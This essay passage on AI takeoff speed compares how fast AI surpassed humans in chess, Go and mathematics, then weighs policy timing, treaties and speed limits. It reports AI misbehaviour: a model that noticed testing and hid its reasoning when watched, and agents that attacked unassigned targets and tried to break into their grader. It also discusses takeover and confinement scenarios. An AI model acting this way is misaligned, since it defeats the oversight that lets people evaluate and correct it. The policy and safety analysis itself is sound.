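### From beginner to better than anyone

Individual skills offer a closer comparison with takeoff, because AI has already passed from amateur level to beyond the best people in several of them. AI Impacts has measured how long this took:

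| Skill | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any person, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Better than any person, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Better than a trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

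Twelve years would be quick for a board game but slow for labelling photographs. Some of the dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 rating from a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source for it. The end date is 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. The computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a computer is the stronger player overall.

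Grace (2020) says in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the start of the Go record is also an informed guess. The figures for draughts and StarCraft come from other AI Impacts (2020) studies.

The human standard is weakest for photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five people, who were the researchers and a few friends. The best trained person in an earlier study got 5.1% wrong. In 2012 a neural network with an error rate of 15.3% beat the median of the five but not the best of them, who got 11% wrong. Another network beat the trained person in 2015, with 4.5%.

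So in those three years AI went from the median of five volunteers to the level of one expert. The gap between amateur and expert is probably much narrower than it could be, because hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, whereas thousands of people have devoted their lives to chess. The contest also measured less than people usually mean by vision. The AI news site AIhub reported that people still recognised objects better than AI in real use, despite the models' good results on standard tests.

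Takeoff also starts at a higher level than these crossings, since an AGI matches professionals rather than beginners. In chess, the computer Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, and computers took another 23 years to overtake the best human player. Even from a professional starting point, the crossing took about twice as long as the takeoff in the running example.

Another advantage of chess is that its rating scale continues past the best human player. From 1957 to 2006, the best program gained about 2,100 points, or 43 a year. By 2020, the best program was rated 3558, about 656 points above Rybka, the first program to overtake every human player. That is a gain of 47 points a year after 2006, and on those ratings the 2020 program should score about 98% against Rybka. Human and computer ratings aren't perfectly comparable, but there is no sign that progress sped up sharply when programs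 passed the human level. This is to be expected, because a chess program can't design a better chess program. An AGI could work on its own successor, and most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on that difference.

### Mathematics since 2023

AI has moved much faster in mathematics. Noahpinion quotes Patel recalling that in 2023 a language model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In October 2025, researchers settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a proof whose code AI had largely written. Both results appear in a timeline kept by Lean FRO, which develops Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that the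 Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt then said GPT-5 had solved an open problem by itself, though other mathematicians had yet to review the work.

The next step was much larger. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that the mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time. In autumn 2026, AI companies and their staff claimed to have solved two of them.

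In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Mint reports that the AI took 88 hours. The proof uses an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow, and the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

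On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a similar result without any outside force. Hindustan Times reported that nobody could fully check the proof because the two hadn't yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on the same day, has much stronger support. It was 17 million lines of Lean code. A computer can confirm that such code proves the statement typed at the top, but people have to confirm that the statement is the right one. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation behind Lean certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checking programs.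 Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

The Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize when The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* appeared in December. Its rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted. The wait is no reason to doubt the computer's check.

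AI therefore went from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis in a little over two years, and from unreliable addition in about three. Counting from the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in 1956, it took seventy years. All three figures are accurate, but the crossing time for mathematics depends on the starting point. The shorter periods measure how fast language models improved, while the seventy years mostly reflect how long researchers took to find a method that could improve so fast.

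The end point is also open to argument. Alpöge chose the approach and directed the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge admitted that he didn't fully understand some of them. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted by The Week, compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering. The proof is still relevant to anyone who wants to know what AI can do. Her objection is stronger as a warning that finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's work, which also includes explaining results and deciding what to study next.

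### From one skill to all of them

Mathematics shows that AI can go from amateur level to surpassing the best people in a few years, at least at finding proofs, without a treaty or a new theory of intelligence. It doesn't show how long the same progress would take for general ability, because AI becomes superintelligent only once it far surpasses the best people in every field, including the slowest. Suppose AI surpasses every mathematician in 2026 but doesn't match ordinary professionals in its last remaining field, law, until 2028. If it then takes ten years to far surpass the best lawyers, AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2038. The fast progress in mathematics affects neither date unless better mathematics also speeds up progress in law.

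The example also shows why takeoff could be shorter than most of these crossings. By the time AI matches professionals in its weakest field, it will already have passed them in many others, so only the slowest fields will still have far to go. We can't use chess or photographs to infer how long those fields will take, because researchers could measure progress in those tasks more precisely than people can score a legal strategy or a foreign policy.

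Patel thinks AI will improve at AI research the way it has at mathematics. He argues that AI improves very quickly wherever a computer can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, and that AI research meets those conditions. If he's right, rapid progress in AI research could speed up AI's progress in all other fields. The comparison with mathematics works better for writing faster code than for choosing a research direction.

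### Has takeoff already begun?

If takeoff has started, recent progress is direct evidence about its speed. About eight years after Christiano published his definition of slow takeoff, participants in another forum discussion disagreed about whether takeoff had started.

One participant asked what anyone could have learned about takeoff since 2018. The old debates were mostly about how fast progress would be once AI was much more advanced than it is today. World output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one, and this participant saw no clear effect of AI on it. On this view, takeoff hasn't begun, so recent progress can't show whether it will be slow.

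Another participant replied that AI's abilities had turned out to be more uneven than people expected. Takeoff used to mean the time between AGI and superintelligence, but researchers have built systems that aren't AGI and can still do many things people once assumed only an AGI could do. These systems already make programmers and mathematicians more productive, so this participant thought takeoff had begun, though not in the way older models of takeoff predicted.

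The sceptic answered that this would make the takeoff fast in Christiano's sense, because weaker AI has not yet transformed the world.

The sceptic is right that smooth progress before AGI doesn't prove that progress will be smooth afterwards. But since 2018, weaker systems have become useful and valuable without AI passing the kind of threshold Yudkowsky described. This supports Christiano on a related part of the dispute, although these systems have not yet changed economic growth in the way he predicted.

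Noah Smith makes the opposite complaint on Noahpinion, that people have become too strict about what counts as an intelligence explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and hardly anyone calls that an intelligence explosion. People still directed most of the research, so it wasn't one in Good's sense, which requires AI to drive its own improvement. But if someone had declared AGI at the start of those three years, many people would have called the same progress a fast takeoff.

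## How does the definition of slow takeoff change policy and safety planning?

People who hope for a slow takeoff usually want time to study weaker AI before stronger AI arrives, to see failures while they are still small, and to pass laws. Each benefit depends on a different kind of slowness. Lessons from one system carry over to the next only if ability rises fairly smoothly. Small failures become visible only if companies use weaker AI before stronger AI exists, which is closer to Christiano's idea of a slow takeoff. Legislators need years to pass laws, regardless of how ability or output changes in that time.

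### What people could do with the time

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the value of extra time depends on which models researchers can study. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. Safety research on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

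If he is right, a year added just before AI becomes dangerous is worth much more than a year added at the start. Two twelve-year takeoffs could differ greatly in safety if one spent ten of those years with systems too weak for anyone to learn much from and the other spent ten with systems just short of dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is less sure that the lessons will last. According to Reed's summary of an interview with him, Irving says all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. He expects a significant change when models become better than their human supervisors, and existing experiments can't show what happens then. He adds that developers can try again when an attempt to make AI more capable fails, because the result is only a weak model, whereas a serious failure of alignment may be irreversible. Even in a smooth takeoff,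 a small gain in AI ability can greatly reduce what people can check, because a supervisor who is slightly better than an AI can usually catch it cheating, but one who is slightly worse may not.

Some existing checks are already getting weaker. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Even ten years of good test results would be weak evidence of safety if the models knew they were being tested.

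Small failures have been easier to find. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to break into the software that graded its work. The attack did little damage, but it was one of the two things that convinced him to call for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, and members of Congress proposed several bills. But two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even a takeoff that gives clear warning years ahead can go badly if the people with the power to act don't believe the warning.

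### Why slow need not mean safe

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else even if takeoff lasted years. He reasoned, as Cotra later did, that a lead of a few months matters more when technology advances faster.

Differences in economic growth could have the same effect. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to China's is multiplied by 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year, so after ten years it is about nine times what it was at the start. Neither country has made a sudden jump, and by most definitions this wouldn't be a fast takeoff.

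Hanson replies that twelve years would give rivals plenty of time to catch up. AI might also speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Both would make a single winner less likely, but they wouldn't remove the danger of a race, because projects that know their rivals are close behind have a strong reason not to pause for safety checks.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different danger in 2025, in which people gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, even if each replacement seemed sensible to those who made it. For example, a government that collected nearly all its revenue from a few data centres could neglect its schools for twenty years without losing much money.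 A longer takeoff doesn't obviously help, because the harm comes from gradual adoption.

Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, worries more about this kind of future than about a rogue superintelligence. In an interview with Shapira titled *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he supports a pause in AI development but would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He mainly fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled, and better alignment could make those companies stronger. If Casper is right, a decade of alignment research would do little to reduce the danger he considers most likely.

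One reply is that gradual change gives people time to notice and to vote for a share of the proceeds. In Plan A, every American receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But the dividend would have to continue after the government no longer needed most people's work. People would be better able to secure it early, while employers and armies still depended on them.

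Competition can also use up the extra time. Rodriguez points out that whenever a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, so companies sometimes hold back despite this risk, but that doesn't show they would do so for twelve years.

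How much safety work gets done during a long takeoff depends on why it is long. If AI turned out to be hard to improve, companies would probably spend nearly all of the time trying to improve it. If they put 5% of their research effort into safety, twelve years would produce the equivalent of 0.6 years of full effort. A two-year pause in which half of all researchers worked on safety would produce the equivalent of one year.

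A slower takeoff probably lowers the risk of a sudden loss of control, because people get more chances to fix AI systems that can't yet defeat them. It is much less certain to lower the risk from a race between rivals, and it may not lower the risk of people gradually losing influence.

### The lead-time test

A gap is long enough for a new law only if the law can take effect within it. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire, now start in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

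Let N be the time people take to notice that they need a measure, L the time from proposal to effect, and G the gap before the danger arrives. The measure is in place in time only if

N + L < G

The table shows how much time would be left before superintelligence if people noticed at once, so that N is zero, and proposed each measure on the day AGI arrived.

| Measure | Time from proposal to effect | Left in a 1-year gap | Left in a 3-year gap | Left in a 12-year gap |
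|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53 | About 1 year | None | 2 years | 11 years |
| Technology to monitor data centres under a treaty, as Alexander describes it | 1 to 2 years | None | 1 to 2 years | 10 to 11 years |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 4.3 years | None | None | 7.7 years |
| EU AI Act, main high-risk duties | 6.6 years | None | None | 5.4 years |

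A law that took as long as the EU's would therefore take effect before the end of a twelve-year gap, but more than three and a half years after the end of a three-year gap. If the first version failed and replacing it took as long, the second would take effect more than thirteen years after AGI, too late even for the twelve-year gap. The spare 5.4 years in the twelve-year case also depend on everyone agreeing that AGI has arrived. Some people say it arrived in 2023 and others expect it in 2028, and a five-year disagreement would use up nearly all of that margin.

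The EU is a slow example because its act covers a whole economy and 27 countries. California's law took about a year, though it is much narrower and followed a more ambitious bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AI also changes during a long legislative process. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the EU's proposal, and legislators then had to write new rules for general-purpose models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in only four years AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

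Legislators don't have to wait for AGI before proposing a law. Suppose AGI arrives in January 2028. For a law with the EU's lead time to take effect by the time superintelligence arrives, it would need to have been proposed by June 2022 if the gap is one year, by June 2024 if it is three years, and by June 2033 if it is twelve.

A legislator therefore cares about the combined length of the timeline and the takeoff. A twelve-year takeoff that starts in 2028 and a three-year takeoff that starts in 2037 both end in 2040, so a legislator who begins work in 2026 has fourteen years in either case. A safety researcher would much prefer the first, because it gives them twelve years to study an AGI instead of three.

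### How one word leads to bad timing

Arnold worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and assume they had plenty of time. Suppose an adviser correctly tells a minister in December 2026 that takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense, with the first one-year doubling of world output starting in January 2031. The minister takes "slow" to mean decades and waits three years before proposing a law. With the EU's lead time, the law's main duties would start in July 2036, more than five years after that doubling began.

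A plan that waits for economic growth has a similar weakness. Suppose a government promises emergency measures once world output grows by more than 10% in a year. In the earlier example where AI output triples every year, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the year it doubles. Growth passes 10% in the third year. If statisticians publish that figure three months after the year ends, the government has nine months before the year of doubling begins. That is enough time to use powers it already has, but not to create an inspectorate.

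The danger might also arrive before the plan takes effect. Kokotajlo objected to output as a measure mainly because people could lose control before growth changed at all. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027 after four years of 3% growth, output would have risen by less than 13% in that time, with no warning in the growth figures.

Waiting for AGI also fails because nobody has the authority to say when it has arrived. Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but ARC Prize looked at the same model and declined to call it that, and the median expert in one large panel expects AGI in 2050. If laws tied duties or subsidies to building AGI, a company could cite the panel to avoid the duties or Brockman to claim the subsidies.

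The term "superintelligence" causes the same trouble. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing it. WLRN reports that a summary of the bill defines artificial superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that have enough ability to dominate people. Under most definitions researchers use, a system that only matches human performance is an AGI. If the final text keeps that wording, the bill would ban both AGI, where a takeoff starts, and superintelligence, where it ends. Someone who supported the bill to prevent superintelligence but still wanted AGI would be supporting a ban on both.

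### Triggers that people can measure

The commenter in Arnold's discussion who wanted to drop "slow" and "fast" cared most about the time between senior officials realising what is coming and AI being able to seize control. Planners can use this interval without agreeing on what AGI is. It includes only the years when governments are likely to take unusual action, so if officials ignored a thirty-year takeoff for the first 29 years, it would count as one year.

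Both ends of this interval are hard to date. The start is unclear because some parts of a government can notice the danger before others do. In September 2026, some members of Congress were writing bills about AI agents that escape control, while the president called the danger a hoax and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The House had one week left to act before its break for the midterm elections. The end is uncertain too. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet, which would be a disaster but still some way short of taking over a country.

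Measures of AI research offer an earlier and more precise signal. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments tie their plans to events anyone can observe, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or the automation of more than half of AI research. Either event should make planners revise any assumption that AGI is far off. The researchers would tie other policies to other evidence, basing help for workers on changes in employment and security rules on what AI can do.

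The second example may not be far away. On Anthropic's own scale, the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, or about four percentage points a month. At that pace it would reach 50% around February 2027. Leading a task under human supervision isn't quite the same as automating it, and the share may not rise in a straight line, but the figures show why a trigger has to come well before the point of danger. If a measure takes six months to set up and must be working when the share reaches 50%, work on it has to start at about 25%. If it takes a year, work has to start when the share is close to zero.

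Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold for research acceleration, described as a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' report that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the document it published with its model Opus 5.5.

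In 2025 Anthropic's policy described the threshold as roughly two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its figure of two isn't a direct test of that wording. Meeting the threshold also depends on whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part AI caused. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, just under two.

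METR's range, from 1.3 to 3, is so wide that whether Anthropic must act depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic must act now if the burden is to show that it is below the threshold, but it can wait if the burden is to show that it is above. A policy that sets a numerical threshold without saying how to treat uncertainty leaves the most important decision to the company.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as another measure to help control the pace of frontier AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A company can calculate it without deciding whether a model is an AGI. But a base model has only been through the first stage of training. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from later stages, and a limit on perplexity would miss it.

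### A decade bought by treaty

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would use an agreement between the United States and China to stretch takeoff from months to years. It calls for all AI research to be public and for dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders, so that no company could race ahead in secret. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives "buy time" as the first principle and total research transparency as the second. He wants AI research to advance every year at a more ordinary pace.

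The agreement would work by controlling chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and nearly all are in the United States, China or countries close to one of the two. The two governments would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. They would find most existing chips through sales records and by locating large data centres, which are hard to hide. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit.

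They would also set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the best human experts. Alexander says the safety of this stage rests mainly on confinement, because nobody could be sure that the AIs shared human goals. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and people would search anyone who entered or left. He admits that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

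The AIs would then do the equivalent of tens of billions of years of human research on alignment, alongside medicine and other problems. People would debate which values the AIs should have, and whether they should follow governments, the public or their own search for moral truth. Around 2040, once people were very confident in the AIs, they would give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders in both countries kept control of ordinary policy. Many people would reject giving AIs that authority even if the AIs were trustworthy.

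Alexander gives another reason not to wait too long: AI might help to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. As safety research continues, the risk from AI falls, but the risk of suffering one of these other disasters in the meantime adds up. He thinks it would take decades for further delay to do more harm than good.

Plan A also depends on technology to monitor data centres, which Alexander estimates needs one or two years of work. In the scenario, AI research restarts under joint rules in early 2030, so a two-year project would have to begin in early 2028, before the agreement exists. If AI can do all the work of the best human researchers by the end of 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects without a slowdown, the project should have begun by the end of 2025. Governments and donors can fund this work without a treaty, which makes it one of the easier parts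 of Plan A to adopt separately.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano, who gave slow takeoff its economic definition in 2018, now wants AI companies to slow down immediately. In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes they won't, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

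These dates are much earlier than the ones he used to give. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now says his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

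Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. That would be a fast takeoff by his own definition, because world output would not have time to double over four years first. His change of mind about speed therefore matters more to planners than whether he ever believed in slow takeoff.

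He favors slowing now, while the models are less dangerous, because companies aren't yet equipped to slow down later. If a company built a very dangerous model and then stopped to study it, a foreign government might steal the model or the methods behind it, and the company would face a less cautious rival with the same technology. He also doubts that companies or governments would notice in time that something had gone wrong. He would use a slowdown to improve security and oversight, so that people could stop later, when it would matter most.

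This partly answers the argument that a year of delay is worth more later. A late pause is more valuable only if it is possible, and security takes time to build. The main weakness is the evidence for the dates. Christiano says that nobody has a quantitative model of takeover risk or a set of similar past events, and that any number is a personal judgement. But his case doesn't require one in three to be right, because even at one in twenty it would still be reasonable to protect the models from theft before building much stronger ones.

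### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. His September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He expects laws to take a long time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

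*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, late November 2026) gives five principles for legislation. The newest is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says could grow. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

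A waiting period sets a minimum length for part of a takeoff. Imagine a chain of models in which each helps to build the next. However quickly they work, the chain can't be shorter than the sum of the waits:

| Wait | 5 models in turn | 10 models in turn | 20 models in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 60 days | 10 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 90 days | 15 months | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |

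In the race timeline of *AI 2040*, AI goes from matching top experts to superintelligence in two months. If that took five models, even a 14-day wait between models would make it take longer. But a 90-day wait would stretch it to twelve years only if there were about 49 models. Companies could also reduce the number of waits by making each model a bigger advance, or by calling a new model an update to an old one. The older model could also keep doing research during each wait. The limit is therefore much better at preventing a takeoff of a few weeks than at producing one of many years.

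Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five principles but sees no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build it safely. He also worries that a company could satisfy the rules only on paper, since the essay doesn't settle who would judge the risk reports. He writes that outside evaluators haven't received quite the access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Casar objects because he wants a ban, and he prefers a law to a blog post.

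### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for shocks than try to control how quickly AI improves. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, so they think society has time to adapt. They favour measures that would be useful however AI develops, such as stronger defences against hacking, reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because they think this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those organisations never making a mistake.

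The approach works best when people can recover from the first failure. A hospital that has practised working without computers can survive a cyberattack and be better prepared for the next one. Such practice wouldn't help if the first serious failure were the takeover Christiano fears. Narayanan and Kapoor do want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, so they haven't ruled out needing a different approach.

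Although they expect slow change, much of what they recommend would be even more useful in a fast takeoff, when, as Bostrom pointed out, people would have to rely on preparations already in place. For example, if superintelligence arrived in three months, a power grid's existing defenses would still protect it, but a bill still in committee would have no effect.

### The American government's refusal to slow down

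The Trump administration rejects a slowdown. Trump called the danger a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His main argument for moving ahead is rivalry. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

This position is consistent if AI will be very powerful but will stay under its owners' control, because a country that slowed down would then give up an advantage and gain little safety. Anyone who expects a gradual takeoff with no loss of control could reasonably agree. China's response to Amodei also gave some support to doubts about cooperation. Alberto reports that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

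The argument is weaker if Christiano is right about security, because a country can't win by racing to build a model that its rival then steals. The administration has also accepted some precautions. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents to China, and with an accord that encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. The government could build on both if it changed its mind. Michael Parekh notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may change what laws are possible, though the president can still veto them.

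### Plans that work under any definition

Some planning rules don't depend on the definition of slow takeoff. One is to start preparing a measure early enough that it would be ready even on the shortest timeline that has a real chance of happening. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI is two years away and a 90% chance that it is fifteen years away. A measure that takes two years to prepare has to start now to be ready in the first case. If it costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage in that case, its expected benefit is $10 billion, and starting early wastes little in the other case.

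Governments can also build the means to slow AI down before they agree on whether to use them. Secure data centres, records of where chips are, ways to check what the chips are being used for, and evaluators inside companies all take time to set up, and setting them up doesn't commit anyone to a pause. These measures would be essential in a one-year takeoff and still useful in a thirty-year one. Even if takeoff never came, they would help somewhat against ordinary spies and criminals.

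Planners should set many early triggers and decide in advance how to respond to each. A government might act if AI does a certain share of AI research, if progress speeds up by a certain amount, or if an AI attacks a target that nobody chose. World output could remain as a late check for changes the other measures missed. For each trigger, planners have to specify who takes the measurement, which period they compare it with, and what happens if the result is uncertain. Anthropic's threshold shows how much trouble comes from leaving these questions until the measurement is close to the threshold.

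Early action will sometimes be wrong, so it should be easy to reverse. An emergency limit could expire after two years unless legislators renewed it. If AI improved more slowly than people feared, the limit would lapse and AI's benefits would arrive somewhat late. If takeoff had begun, legislators could renew the limit in a few days instead of taking another six and a half years to write one.
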